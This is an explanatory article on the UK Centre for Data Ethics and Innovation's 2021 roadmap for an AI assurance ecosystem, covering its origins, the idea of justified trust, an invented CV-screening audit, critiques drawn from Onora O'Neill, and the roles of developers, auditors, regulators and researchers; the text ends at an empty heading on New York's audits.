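# The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's 2021 roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem

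## Origins of the roadmap, 2018 to December 2021

*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) is a plan for an industry that would check AI systems much as auditors check company accounts. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an expert body within the UK government, published it on 8 December 2021. AI assurance means evaluating evidence about whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result to people deciding whether to rely on it. Some established firms and start-ups already sold such services in 2021, but they had little agreement on what to check or which standards to use. The CDEI wanted the UK to have a "thriving and effective" assurance ecosystem within five years. This ecosystem includes AI developers and buyers, the firms that check AI systems, and the regulators, standards bodies, professional bodies and researchers those firms depend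 on.

### An adviser without powers

The government announced the CDEI in its Autumn Budget of 2017 and settled the details a year later. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) set them out in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), its response to a public consultation. The CDEI would be an advisory committee of the department, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair answered to the Secretary of State and had to agree each year's work programme with the minister. The CDEI was to look for gaps in the governance of data and AI, set out good practice and advise ministers. It was not a regulator and had no legal power to demand information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had told the department in August 2018 that it welcomed the decision not to give the CDEI a regulatory role.

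DCMS intended to secure the CDEI's position later through an Act of Parliament, and it left the question of special powers until then. Respondents to the consultation had also disagreed about what the CDEI was for. Businesses preferred voluntary codes of conduct to new regulation. Some charities and academics doubted that the CDEI could challenge unethical practice while keeping close links to industry.

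The Act was not passed, but the organisation grew. Its two-year review, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), reports that its staff rose from 3 in 2018 to 46 in 2021, and its annual budget from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22. At that size and with no powers, it could do research, bring people together and try to persuade them, but it could not check the country's AI systems itself.

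### What auditors, certifiers and accreditors do

The audit of company accounts shows how assurance works. A company's directors draw up the accounts and have reasons to make the figures look good. Investors and lenders want to rely on those figures but cannot go through the books themselves. An independent accountancy firm therefore examines the records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free from material fraud or error, so that investors and lenders can act on them with some confidence.

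The CDEI saw the same gap in knowledge around AI. In *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), it gave the example of an employer who buys an off-the-shelf AI recruitment tool. Neither the employer nor the applicants built the tool, but both need to trust it, and they may need to know which data its developer used to train it.

Four terms recur in the CDEI's work:

- An audit is an outside review or examination of an organisation, a process or a system.
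- Certification is an independent body's statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard.
- Accreditation is recognition that a certifier, auditor or other checker is competent; the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, for example, accredits laboratories that test for asbestos.
- A technical standard is a specification of good practice, usually voluntary, on which experts agree by consensus in a standards organisation.

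### From public standards to biased algorithms

The word "assurance" was first applied to the CDEI in a different sense from the roadmap's. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020), the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards in public office, reviewed the public sector's use of AI. It concluded that the government was failing on openness, because outsiders could hardly find out where public bodies were using machine learning. Some contributors wanted an authority to license the technology, modelled on the fertility treatment regulator. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, had called for an expert commission on algorithms. The Committee agreed that regulators needed independent advice but rejected a new AI regulator, because it would inevitably overlap with existing regulators, which had to deal with AI in their own fields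 anyway. It recommended a "regulatory assurance body" to find gaps in regulation and advise regulators, and thought the CDEI should take on this role once the government had clarified the CDEI's purpose.

Such a body would have examined the coverage of regulation rather than AI systems. The CDEI's launch announcement, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes world first roadmap*, nevertheless named the Committee on Standards in Public Life among those who had called for an ecosystem of assurance tools and services. That is a generous reading, because none of the Committee's fifteen recommendations called for a market of independent checkers. Where the Committee wanted public bodies to assess the impact of AI, it wanted the assessments to be mandatory and public. Its preference for existing regulators over a new one did carry over into the roadmap.

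The government took until May 2021 to reply. In its *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021), DCMS left the CDEI's functions and legal status undecided and pointed to a new forum of existing regulators to find gaps in regulation. It envisaged more practical work for the CDEI, such as partnerships with particular organisations and help with testing possible interventions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which later took over the assurance work, told the Committee that the CDEI's primary role was developing tools and techniques for responsible adoption.

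A second line of work led to the roadmap more directly. In 2018 the government commissioned the CDEI to study bias in decisions that organisations make with algorithms. The resulting *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), published that November, covers recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The CDEI was concerned that an algorithm can obscure who is responsible for an unfair decision, and it insisted that an organisation's leaders stay accountable whether software or people make the day-to-day decisions. A manager who is accountable for a bought-in tool needs a way to find out whether it discriminates, and few organisations have the expertise in-house. As a remedy, the CDEI proposed "an ecosystem of industry standards and professional services". In its *Overview of our review into bias in algorithmic decision making* (2020), it announced a programme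 of work on AI assurance as one of the follow-up steps.

The CDEI was more willing to ask for binding rules on the state's own algorithms. The trade magazine Civil Service World used that part of the review for its headline, *Government review calls for mandatory transparency in public sector use of algorithms*.

### Compliance and risk

The CDEI set out its early thinking in three blog posts, published daily from 15 to 17 April 2021. In the first, it observed that people in the AI field used "audit" for two different activities. One resembles a financial audit, in which a reviewer compares what an organisation does with a set of rules. The other, the bias audit, comes from research on discrimination. Sociologists have sent out pairs of equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compared the responses. A bias auditor similarly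 submits inputs to software and observes the outputs.

The second post, *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), is about the people who need assurance, from ministers and regulators to the job applicants and citizens whom a system affects. Their interests conflict. For example, a developer may argue that it only supplied a tool and the buyer must use it properly, while the buyer argues that the developer must make it work. The CDEI thought both might be responsible in practice, and that regulators had not yet given the guidance needed to settle the matter.

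The third, *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), divided assurance methods into two families. Compliance assurance compares a system, an organisation or a person with an existing standard. It includes certification, accreditation, accounting-style audits and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement. It needs independent third parties both to write the standard and to check compliance. Risk assurance asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what harm it might do. Its methods include impact assessment before a system is used, impact evaluation afterwards, bias audits and red teaming, in which people act as adversaries to expose weaknesses. Someone has to judge which risks matter, and that person can work for the organisation that uses the system. Outsiders may bring expertise, but the CDEI did not think their independence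 strictly necessary.

A compliance check on a recruitment tool might test whether the difference in selection rates between men and women stays below a limit set by a standard. A risk assessment would examine who could lose out from the tool and how, including in ways that no standard covers.

The CDEI made this distinction because it saw people choosing the wrong method. Some wanted impact assessments to demonstrate compliance, which made the assessments complex and burdensome. Others expected audits to answer broad questions that they are poorly suited to answer. The CDEI suggested using compliance methods for basic quality and safety problems that recur in many settings, and leaving problems specific to one setting to the organisation that knows that setting. Ideally, a developer would test for bias itself and then have an outside body check the work.

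The CDEI acknowledged a weakness in this scheme. Compliance assurance needs commonly accepted standards, and for AI these were mostly missing. International standards organisations had several projects under way, but the CDEI was not sure that they would produce unambiguous, measurable standards. It also thought it unlikely that everyone would accept a single concept of fairness, and considered having several accepted ways of measuring bias from which people could choose. A fixed standard would therefore be especially hard to get for bias, the problem that had started the programme. By December the CDEI had stopped sorting assurance methods into two categories. Its extended roadmap, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), places them on a spectrum from impact assessment to formal verification.

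### The National AI Strategy and the appeal of assurance

On 21 April 2021, four days after the third post, the European Commission released its draft AI Act, a single law for AI across all sectors of the EU economy. The CDEI called it the most ambitious attempt yet to regulate the technology and cited it in support of its own project in a commentary titled *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act highlights the need for an effective...* (2021). Developers subject to the law would need a way to demonstrate compliance, including British firms that sold AI in Europe, whatever the UK decided to do.

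When the UK government published its ten-year *National AI Strategy* (2021) in September, it had not decided how to govern and regulate AI. The strategy aimed for "the most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance in the world" and set deadlines for some of the steps. The CDEI's assurance roadmap was due within three months. Within six months, the government would pilot an AI Standards Hub to coordinate the UK's part in writing global standards, and publish a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, on AI governance and regulation.

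Since 2018 the government's position had been that a blanket law on AI would be inappropriate and that the regulators of each sector were best placed to act. The National AI Strategy gave several reasons. What counts as the AI part of a product keeps changing, many of the harms also occur without AI, and the details vary too much between uses for a general law to cover them. Regulators who already knew their industries could also respond faster than Parliament could agree on a regime for everyone. But ministers conceded that regulators might contradict one another, that their remits overlapped, and that some issues could fall outside all of their remits. They therefore left three main options open for the White Paper: removing some existing rules, keeping the sector-based approach, or adding principles or rules for AI across all sectors.

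Assurance suited a government in this position because, under any of the three options, companies would have to show buyers and regulators that their systems worked. Ministers could also begin to encourage a market for checking those systems without passing a law. Chris Philp, the technology minister, wrote in the roadmap's foreword that those who build and use AI needed the means to ensure that it is effective, safe and fair, "as a market-based complement to more formal regulation". There was also an economic motive. The British cyber security industry had 43,000 full-time workers in 2019 and added almost £4 billion to national output, and the CDEI suggested that AI assurance could be worth billions too if it developed in the same way.

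Assurance was meant to complement more formal regulation of AI, but in December 2021 the government had not yet said what that regulation would be. The CDEI went further than the minister in the extended version, writing that assurance could work "alongside or as an alternative to" formal compliance. In such cases the checker would measure a system against an industry code, a set of ethical guidelines or an organisation's own values. The CDEI saw this as particularly useful because AI is so complex that meaningful regulation is hard to write. Under this approach, a company may have no legal duty to have its systems checked.

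### The publication of 8 December 2021

The CDEI published three documents together. The short roadmap is for decision-makers and lists six priorities, including stimulating demand for assurance and opening AI systems to independent researchers. The extended version contains more of the research and examples. The AI assurance guide is for practitioners and others who provide or use assurance, according to the CDEI's publication page for *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*. All three are based on the idea of justified trust, meaning trust placed in something that deserves it.

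To research the roadmap, the CDEI reviewed the literature and the existing market, compared AI with fields where assurance is mature, and held workshops and interviews with researchers and practitioners. A team at University College London, which had already surveyed methods of auditing AI, ran four pilots on the use of AI in industry. The CDEI also drew on its own experience with public bodies in recruitment, policing and defence. Its partners around that time included Police Scotland, which wanted a way to govern data-driven technology, and the Ministry of Defence, which was drawing up ethical principles for AI.

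The CDEI's evidence was a fair basis for describing how assurance works and where AI assurance fell short, but a weaker one for a forecast, since a few pilots cannot show how many companies will pay for checks that no law requires. The CDEI also had survey evidence that over a fifth of organisations planning to introduce AI, but not yet using it, saw uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier. Assurance might ease that worry, though clearer rules would address it more directly.

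The first reactions were favourable, but most of them appeared in the CDEI's own announcement. Rumman Chowdhury, who worked at Twitter and sat on the CDEI's advisory board, praised the roadmap as a significant early contribution. The Confederation of British Industry said the steps would help embed trust in AI. The head of standards at the British Standards Institution, which stood to write some of the standards, welcomed the plans. Civil Service World reported the story on 24 December under the headline *DCMS body flags need for artificial-intelligence work to be audited* (2021).

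Only techUK, the technology industry's trade association, expressed caution. Its deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, welcomed the ambition but wanted the checks to be "genuinely pro-innovation, proportionate and well aligned with existing standards and regulation". Many of techUK's members build or sell AI and could expect to bear much of the cost.

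## What the roadmap meant by AI assurance and justified trust

The CDEI used "assurance" to mean evaluating and communicating evidence. An auditor can do this well and still leave a buyer with less confidence than before. The CDEI allowed for this, since it wanted people to be able to direct "their trust or distrust accordingly".

The CDEI thought AI needed more checking than ordinary software for several reasons. An AI system acts with some autonomy, so it can be hard to hold a particular person responsible when it causes harm. It is often too complex for users or the people it affects to trace the causes of a decision. The same system may also operate in many countries and social settings where people disagree about the values it should follow.

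The UK government later changed the definition. Its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* defines assurance in terms of whether a system meets "relevant criteria", which may be regulations, standards, ethical guidelines or an organisation's own values. This is easier to check than trustworthiness, but a system can satisfy the values of the company that built it and still be untrustworthy.

### Trust and trustworthiness

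Something is trustworthy if it deserves trust, but people can distrust it anyway, or trust something that doesn't deserve it. Of the four combinations of trust and trustworthiness, the CDEI named three and left the fourth, justified distrust, implicit.

| | People trust the system | People do not trust the system |
|---|---|---|
| It deserves trust | Justified trust: people gain the benefits of a good system | Unjustified mistrust: people lose those benefits |
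| It does not deserve trust | Misplaced trust: people risk harm by relying on it | Justified distrust: people avoid a bad system |

In a footnote, the CDEI cited the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. In a March 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gave examples of misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. Investors, including professionals, entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Some parents refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly believed it was riskier than measles. A campaign to raise trust in general would have helped the parents but made things worse for the investors.

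### The information problem and the communication problem

The CDEI argued that organisations have to overcome two problems to build justified trust. The information problem is evaluating reliably and consistently whether a system is trustworthy. The communication problem is getting the evidence, in a usable form, to the people who must decide whether to rely on the system.

Suppose a laboratory tests a recruitment tool thoroughly and reports the results in 200 pages of statistics. The laboratory learns how good the tool is, but a personnel manager who cannot follow the statistics does not. Now suppose a developer puts a simple quality mark on a tool that nobody has tested. Every buyer understands the mark, but no evidence supports it. The mark is probably more dangerous than the unreadable report because buyers will act on it.

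### The five elements in an invented case

The CDEI took its structure for an assurance engagement from the accounting profession, which it thought had set out the requirements most clearly. Accountants specify five elements, which the following invented case illustrates. An employer buys a tool that sifts CVs. In the first month, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool shortlists 30 of the men and 21 of the women. The employer asks an auditor to check the tool.

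- Three parties: the developer is the responsible party, who answers for the tool. The auditor is the practitioner, who checks it. The employer is the assurance user, who relies on the result.
- Subject matter: this must be something the auditor can identify and measure consistently. "The tool's effect on women's careers" is too vague. "The shortlisting rates of men and women this month" is suitable.
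- Criteria: these are the benchmarks for the evaluation. Here the developer and the employer agree beforehand that the women's rate should be at least 0.80 of the men's.
- Evidence: there must be enough of it, and it must be relevant and reliable. The auditor obtains all 200 applications and the tool's decision on each, rather than a sample that the developer has picked.
- Conclusion: the auditor reports that the tool shortlisted 30% of the men and 21% of the women. The ratio is 0.70, so the tool missed the agreed minimum.

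The auditor can also report how strong this evidence is. By a standard statistical test, if the tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in seven. If the same rates held for 2,000 applicants, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The auditor could also resubmit the same CVs with only the names changed, to see whether the tool responds to the applicant's apparent sex.

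But none of this settles whether the tool is fair. Suppose 40 of the men and 28 of the women had the qualifications for the job, and everyone on the shortlist was qualified. The tool then picked 75% of the qualified candidates in each group, so by that measure it treated men and women equally. Someone could still ask whether the job needed those qualifications. If the developer defined "qualified" based on the people the employer had hired in the past, the tool may repeat the employer's old preferences. Choosing between the two measures is a moral and legal judgement, which the employer can't settle by collecting more data about the shortlist.

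The CDEI accepted that nobody could give a formal guarantee of fairness. It kept its earlier idea of a few accepted ways to measure bias, and added that guidance should explain where each is appropriate and that the acceptable amount of bias should depend on the context. It thought this could also clarify how to interpret the Equality Act 2010, the main British law against discrimination, for algorithms. Measuring bias conflicts with the privacy practice of collecting as little personal data as possible, because the auditor needs to know each applicant's sex.

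The CDEI wrote that when people disagree about an assessment, the assurance user's criteria matter most, or at least the assurance user must agree with criteria set by someone else. In the invented case, the assurance user is the employer. The women the tool rejected had no say in whether 0.80 was good enough. The CDEI did want people in their position to understand enough about a system to exercise their rights, but an engagement of this kind need not consult them.

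### Choosing a technique

On the spectrum that replaced the CDEI's division into compliance and risk, impact assessment suits harms that are uncertain, ambiguous or not yet observable, and it depends on expert judgement. Formal verification, at the opposite end, works only for properties that someone can state exactly and measure objectively. The rule for choosing is that the more measurable the subject, the more objective the method can be. Applied to the CV tool, the eight techniques in the CDEI's diagram could answer questions like these:

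| Technique | A question about the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before the employer uses the tool, who might lose out from it, and how? |
| Impact evaluation | After a year of use, who did lose out? |
| Bias audit | Do shortlisting rates differ between groups? |
| Compliance audit | Did the employer follow data protection law and its own hiring policy? |
| Certification | Does an independent body confirm that the tool meets a published standard? |
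| Conformity assessment | Before the tool goes on sale, does it meet the requirements that apply to it? |
| Performance testing | How often does the tool agree with expert recruiters on a fixed set of CVs? |
| Formal verification | Is there a proof that changing only the applicant's name never changes the score? |

The CDEI gave a real example of nearly every technique. Its example of impact assessment was the Canadian government's mandatory questionnaire, in which departments answer 48 questions about the risks of an automated decision system and 33 about how they will reduce them. Its example for compliance audits was the non-profit ForHumanity, which wants audit rules to be binary, so that an organisation either complies or does not. Such a rule is much easier to write for a minimum ratio than for a broad requirement like "treat applicants fairly".

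No single assurance technique is enough. A performance test can show that a system meets its requirements, but not that the requirements were right, and the CDEI noted that most software accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The AI assurance guide for practitioners explains in more detail which techniques suit which subjects. The CDEI intended to keep updating it as practice developed.

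The CDEI also warned against several misuses of assurance. One is certifying a system when no standard exists. The certificate then depends on the assessor's opinion and will either give buyers false confidence or fail to convince them. Another is offering certainty about something that is only probable, for example by promising that a system will not harm society. People who believe the promise may stop looking for harm. A third is applying one objective criterion of fairness in every context, although a fair distribution of outcomes in marketing is very different from one in medicine. The CDEI described the opposite mistake too, which is using an open-ended assessment where a simple test against an accepted standard would do.

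### O'Neill's case against audit culture

O'Neill is an awkward authority for a plan to build an auditing industry, because she argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), a set of extracts from her Reith Lectures, that a culture of audit can damage trust. British governments had extended audit from company accounts to schools, hospitals, universities and the police. Good teaching and good care are hard to measure, so officials used things that were easy to count, such as exam passes and waiting lists. Institutions then had reason to improve those numbers. A school might choose an exam board with easier papers even if the course was worse, and a hospital might favour the procedures that shortened its waiting list fastest, even if other patients had greater medical need.

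Professionals also had to spend more time on records that would protect them from complaints. In theory they had become more accountable to the public, but O'Neill thought that in practice they answered to regulators, government departments and funders. More openness did not solve the problem either, because people cannot judge large amounts of information that they have no means of checking, and O'Neill considered deception a greater enemy of trust than secrecy.

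The hypothetical CV tool could go wrong in the same way. Its developer could reach the agreed minimum by shortlisting 26 men instead of 30. The ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.81, but no more women would get interviews.

O'Neill pointed out that reports of mistrust had grown in the same years as audit, but this is the weaker part of her argument. Both trends could have other causes, and in the same lectures she doubted that polls reveal whom people really trust. Her examples of perverse incentives are more convincing because they explain how the damage happens.

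O'Neill's alternative, "intelligent accountability", leaves institutions some room to govern themselves within a framework of reporting. They explain their successes and failures to independent people who have the time and experience to judge the evidence. The reports are not fully standardised, because much of what matters is hard to measure. In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill added that accountability should give professionals an incentive to act well and give non-experts evidence they can use. Hospital consent forms often fail to give patients such evidence. The doctor may well be trustworthy, but a patient who cannot understand the form has no better grounds for trust after signing it.

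The communication problem the CDEI described is very close to this last point, and its stress on communication partly answers O'Neill. It also agreed that some subjects need expert judgement rather than measurement, and it warned that organisations might soothe people with "empty explanations". But O'Neill wanted people to be able to question a source and check what it told them, which takes more than a simpler summary. A certificate is easy to read partly because it leaves out the details a sceptic would ask about. The CDEI also favoured automated tests wherever possible because they are cheap to repeat on a large scale, but a fixed test is the easiest kind to game. It cited Volkswagen as an example of this danger, because the company had programmed its cars to display false emissions figures during testing. It called for continuing vigilance and scrutiny, a much less specific remedy than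 O'Neill's.

### A commentary from inside the industry

Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022), in *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, discussed justified trust from the point of view of those who sell assurance. All six authors worked at Holistic AI, a London firm that the CDEI had used as its example of risk assessment. Three were also at University College London, whose researchers had partnered with the CDEI on its pilot projects with private companies.

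They agreed that justified trust needs certification, both to verify that a developer has reduced a system's risks and to show that the assurer has done the work properly. But certification would take years, and firms were already selling assurance. In the meantime, they wrote, these firms could give "implicit accreditation", effectively taking on the risk and responsibility if the system fails. They wanted a way to share that risk with the developer. Holistic AI had a commercial interest in such an arrangement, but the problem is real, because a buyer who sees a well-known assurer's name on a report may treat it as a guarantee.

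Barrance and colleagues were more critical of the comparison with accounting and cyber security. Both are mature industries with established rules, and neither has to cover as wide a range of subjects as AI assurance. AI also changes quickly, so a standard may be out of date soon after experts agree on it. They expected it to be very difficult to explain results to many different audiences without oversimplifying them. This criticism is harder to attribute to self-interest, because the comparison reflects well on the industry they worked in.

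### Does a lack of trust hold back adoption?

The CDEI also argued that assurance would speed up the adoption of AI, on the premise that organisations and consumers hold back because they do not trust it. Its main evidence about British organisations was its own survey, still unpublished in December 2021, in which over a fifth of organisations planning to use AI named legal and regulatory uncertainty as a barrier. An organisation can worry about the law while fully trusting the product, and the figure leaves out organisations that had no plans to use AI. For the public, the CDEI cited research for the Open Data Institute that found people share more data when trust is higher. This finding is only an association, and it concerns data sharing rather than the use of AI.

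Later evidence from businesses suggests that trust plays a smaller role. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, the most common reasons businesses gave for not using AI were that they had found no need for it or lacked the skills. According to the DSIT figures in Nasstar's *The AI skills gap uncovered*, 16% were using AI and 80% had no active plans to adopt it. Fewer businesses cited ethical concerns, but those that did considered them the most significant barrier, ahead of high costs and unclear regulation. Distrust may therefore be decisive for only a minority of businesses.

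A survey of small firms gives the CDEI's premise some support. The research company Strand Partners surveyed 1,320 of them for *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, and the barriers were cost, skills and a need to see proof that the technology works. The trade site SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* (2026) listed the same barriers as cost, skills and trust. Assurance can provide proof that a product works, and the CDEI had expected the need for such proof to be the main source of demand for assurance in most industries. A small firm that wants this proof may be less interested in an ethical audit than in a test of whether the tool saves time.

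The British public uses AI widely despite having little trust in it. In EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026), 74% of the 1,000 British consumers surveyed had recently used AI, but only 14% were comfortable with fully autonomous AI. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), the share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Only 37% trusted that companies using AI would protect their data.

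These figures fit well with O'Neill's distinction between what people tell pollsters and what they rely on, but the distinction does not show that distrust is harmless. Someone who lets a chatbot draft an email may still refuse an AI diagnosis, and a job applicant often cannot refuse to be screened by AI. O'Neill thought that when people have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust.

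The figures also suggest that preventing harm from misplaced trust, the CDEI's other reason for assurance, deserves at least as much weight as encouraging adoption. The UK government's *AI skills for life and work* found that 73% of the public had used AI in their daily lives in the past month, but only 28% felt confident in their ability to use it.

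## The actors and the six priorities in the roadmap

An auditor cannot by itself supply the standard for checking an AI system or give buyers a reason to believe that the auditor is competent. The CDEI therefore described a network of roles that depend on one another, and named six areas in which the UK had to develop this network.

### Four groups of actors

The AI supply chain consists of the developers who build a system, the executives who buy and deploy it, the frontline staff who use it and the individuals it affects. Assurance providers are auditors, certifiers and companies' internal assurance teams. Academic researchers, journalists and activists make up the independent research group. The "supporting structures" are government, regulators, standards bodies, professional bodies and accreditation bodies.

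The CDEI listed what each actor contributes and what it needs before it can trust. The main ones are:

| Actor | What it must show or provide | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Proof that it builds responsibly and follows rules and standards | Clear standards, rules and guidance |
| Executive | Proof to the board, users and regulators that purchased systems meet standards | Evidence from developers and vendors |
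| Frontline user | An account of the system's compliance for the people it affects | An understanding of that compliance and of the results to expect |
| Affected individual | Nothing | Enough understanding of the system's use to exercise their rights |
| Independent assurance provider | Clear evidence that its customers can understand | Agreed standards and reliable information about the system |
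| Researcher | Findings about risks, and new ways to check for them | Access to companies' systems and documents |
| Regulator | Confirmation that systems comply with its rules | A suitable mandate, skills and resources |
| Accreditation body | Recognition of competent assurance providers | Reliable evidence of good practice |

A recruiter can explain a CV-sifting tool to an applicant only if the employer has evidence about it. That evidence comes from the developer or from an auditor, who needs an agreed standard to assess the tool against. Real supply chains are often longer, because a system can pass through several companies before it reaches the public. The applicant does not have to supply evidence, but usually does not choose or pay the auditor either.

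Some actors have two roles. A regulator can both set rules and inspect. The ICO, for example, publishes guidance on AI and data protection, and its teams check whether organisations comply. Government departments make policy on AI, but when they buy a system they need the same evidence as an executive buying one.

### Demand and the market

In 2021 the CDEI found limited demand for assurance, mostly on topics that could damage a company's reputation. Many organisations did not know which risks to check or who in the supply chain was accountable for them. The CDEI proposed clarifying both, with guidance from regulators and professional bodies, so that companies would ask for evidence about the risks they were accountable for.

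The CDEI also recognised that a company buying assurance to protect its reputation can choose the checks it expects to pass, a practice known as ethics washing. Better information does not solve this problem. The vendor of a CV tool might commission an audit of bias by sex, where it expects a good result, and leave out age and disability. The auditor's report could then mislead buyers even if every sentence in it were true. The CDEI proposed defining requirements across all the relevant risks and holding organisations to them, but left open who would do so where no regulator had set the requirement.

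The second priority was the market for AI assurance, which the CDEI considered young, fragmented and focused on the needs of developers. Some industries can do much of the checking themselves. Banks, for example, have in-house teams that manage the risks of their financial models. Most companies lack the skills to do this, and a buyer has good reason to doubt a developer's report on its own product. The CDEI wanted large and small independent providers, with teams that combined data scientists, auditors and risk specialists. Government, regulators and companies were to jointly "shape" this market, which was the vaguest of the six remedies. The CDEI's own part was to publish its guide and bring practitioners together.

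### Why process and measurement standards came first

There was no shortage of projects to write AI standards in 2021, but the CDEI thought that many were of little use for assurance. Without commonly accepted standards, it regarded existing AI "audits" as closer to advice, because the result depended so heavily on the auditor's judgement. It distinguished four kinds of technical standard:

- Foundational standards define terms, so that a buyer and an auditor mean the same thing by them.
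- Process standards describe how an organisation should manage its work, such as how it identifies risks and monitors a system in use. An independent body can certify organisations against some of them. The CDEI's example was ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that was still in draft.
- Measurement standards specify how to measure something, such as the difference in shortlisting rates between men and women, without saying how large it may be.
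- Performance standards set the acceptable level, such as a minimum ratio between the two rates.

A performance standard is the most useful kind for a pass-or-fail test, but the hardest to agree on. Experts must first settle how to measure the property, and even then the right threshold varies with the system's use. A medical system, for example, needs to be far more accurate than one that recommends films. The CDEI therefore wanted standards bodies to start with process and measurement standards.

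Measurement standards are useful even when several measures of bias are accepted, because a buyer can interpret a result if the auditor states which measure the audit used. The CDEI's example for process standards was the early certification of sustainable farming, in which certifiers checked farming practices because these were easier to observe than the effects on the environment. Good processes can also catch faults that a test of one component misses, such as a harmful interaction between components or a gradual decline after launch.

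A well-managed company can still release a discriminatory tool, just as a farm can follow every approved practice and still pollute a river. A certificate for the company's management therefore gives a buyer only indirect evidence about the product. The CDEI accepted that many systems would need checking against several kinds of standard.

The UK also had an interest in moving early. The current international standards for quality management and information security grew out of British ones, and the CDEI hoped the UK could have similar influence over AI.

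### Checking the checkers

On professionalisation, the CDEI found no clear direction. Buyers needed some way to tell a competent assurance provider from an incompetent one, and accreditation could provide it at three levels:

- Individuals can earn chartered status from a professional body, based on their qualifications, integrity and practice. Others may still do the work without it.
- A specific service can be accredited, such as a scheme that certifies companies against a standard for managing AI.
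- A whole firm can gain recognition for its expertise, as law firms do with the Law Society's Lexcel quality mark.

Accountancy combines several levels of accreditation. A company can hire an audit firm accredited by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, and the individual auditors can also be chartered accountants.

The CDEI judged that accrediting specific services would be a "practical first step". This requires a standard in only one area, whereas accrediting a firm requires agreement on good practice in every area where the firm works, but a buyer learns nothing about the firm's other services. Even this step had to wait, because nobody could judge a certification scheme for AI management until the AI management standard existed.

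The CDEI expected customers, and regulators in some fields, to ask for accreditation over time. It did not expect accreditation to become universal or compulsory, and thought that was probably for the best because strict entry rules could keep out innovative newcomers. It was unclear who should run accreditation. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the accountants' institute and BCS, the professional body for computing, each had some of the necessary expertise. The CDEI proposed a forum where these three bodies and the Financial Reporting Council would work out the options.

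### Regulators and independent researchers

The fifth priority was regulation. A few regulators had begun work on AI by 2021. The ICO was developing an AI auditing framework with tools for its own inspectors, guidance for organisations and a toolkit they could use to check their own systems. The medicines regulator was adapting its rules for medical devices to AI. Other regulators had little expertise, and some had overlapping remits.

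The CDEI wanted regulators to turn their concerns into assurable requirements, meaning rules that someone can check an organisation has met. For example, a regulator could replace "Recruitment tools must be fair", which is not assurable, with "Employers must calculate shortlisting rates by sex every year and keep the results". Private providers could then do much of the routine checking, while regulators concentrated on risky, disputed or new uses. Regulators would still have to decide when to inspect a system themselves and when to rely on someone else's check.

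The sixth priority was independent research. The CDEI cited Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped uncover racial and gender bias in AI services from Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. Cyber security had a more established way of using independent research. Many companies tell outside researchers how to report a security flaw, and some pay a reward, or "bug bounty", for finding one. The AI industry had weaker links with researchers, and the roadmap's remedy was for companies to give researchers more access.

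The CDEI particularly wanted companies to make room for "solution-focused" research. The risk is that a company that chooses which researchers to admit may prefer those unlikely to embarrass it. Buolamwini did not need an invitation because she tested commercial products from the outside.

### Could AI assurance grow like cyber security?

The CDEI made the economic case for the roadmap by comparing AI assurance with the UK cyber security industry, which was worth nearly £4 billion in 2019. It also cited research for the Open Data Institute that counted 890 data assurance firms in the UK with 30,000 staff. More than half of these firms were under ten years old.

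The cyber security figure covers the whole industry, including companies that sell protective software rather than checks. For AI assurance to grow in the same way, buyers would need a strong reason of their own to pay for it. A company with poor cyber security can lose its own money and data, but when a CV tool discriminates, the harm falls mainly on rejected applicants, who may never find out, and the employer may lose little unless someone sues. Buyers would also need to recognise good work. Cyber security buyers could do this partly through an established international standard, but AI assurance had no equivalent in 2021. The comparison was reasonable as an ambition, but the CDEI had little evidence that these conditions would hold.

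### Five tensions and a balance of roles

The CDEI expected some conflicts to persist even in a mature ecosystem, and described five:

- Regulators may want specific rules that they can enforce, while the government prefers not to set them. Ministers may fear setting the bar too low too early, or think that some questions of fairness are not for the state to decide.
- Governments, regulators, developers and executives each weigh innovation against risk differently.
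- Developers and executives would each like the other to be accountable for an AI system's decisions.
- Openness about how a system works can help people to game it. An applicant who knows which words a CV tool rewards can simply add them.
- People want reassurance and companies want to give it, so both may settle for an explanation that means very little.

Mature ecosystems can therefore fail. Besides Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests, the CDEI cited the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies gave their highest rating to securities backed by risky mortgages and ignored the chance that many borrowers would default at the same time.

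The CDEI concluded that the remedy was a balance of roles, with every actor playing its part, and that a "set-and-forget" testing regime would not be enough. Central regulators would lack the capacity to do all the checking, and relying on them would hold up innovation. If developers assessed themselves, nobody would define good practice or give outsiders a reason to believe the results.

Credit ratings are an awkward precedent for this plan because the banks that issued the securities paid the agencies to rate them. In a market for AI assurance, a developer or employer will likewise often pay the auditor. The many actors will not balance one another unless one of them can act against the wishes of the company that pays.

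### New York's compulsory audits

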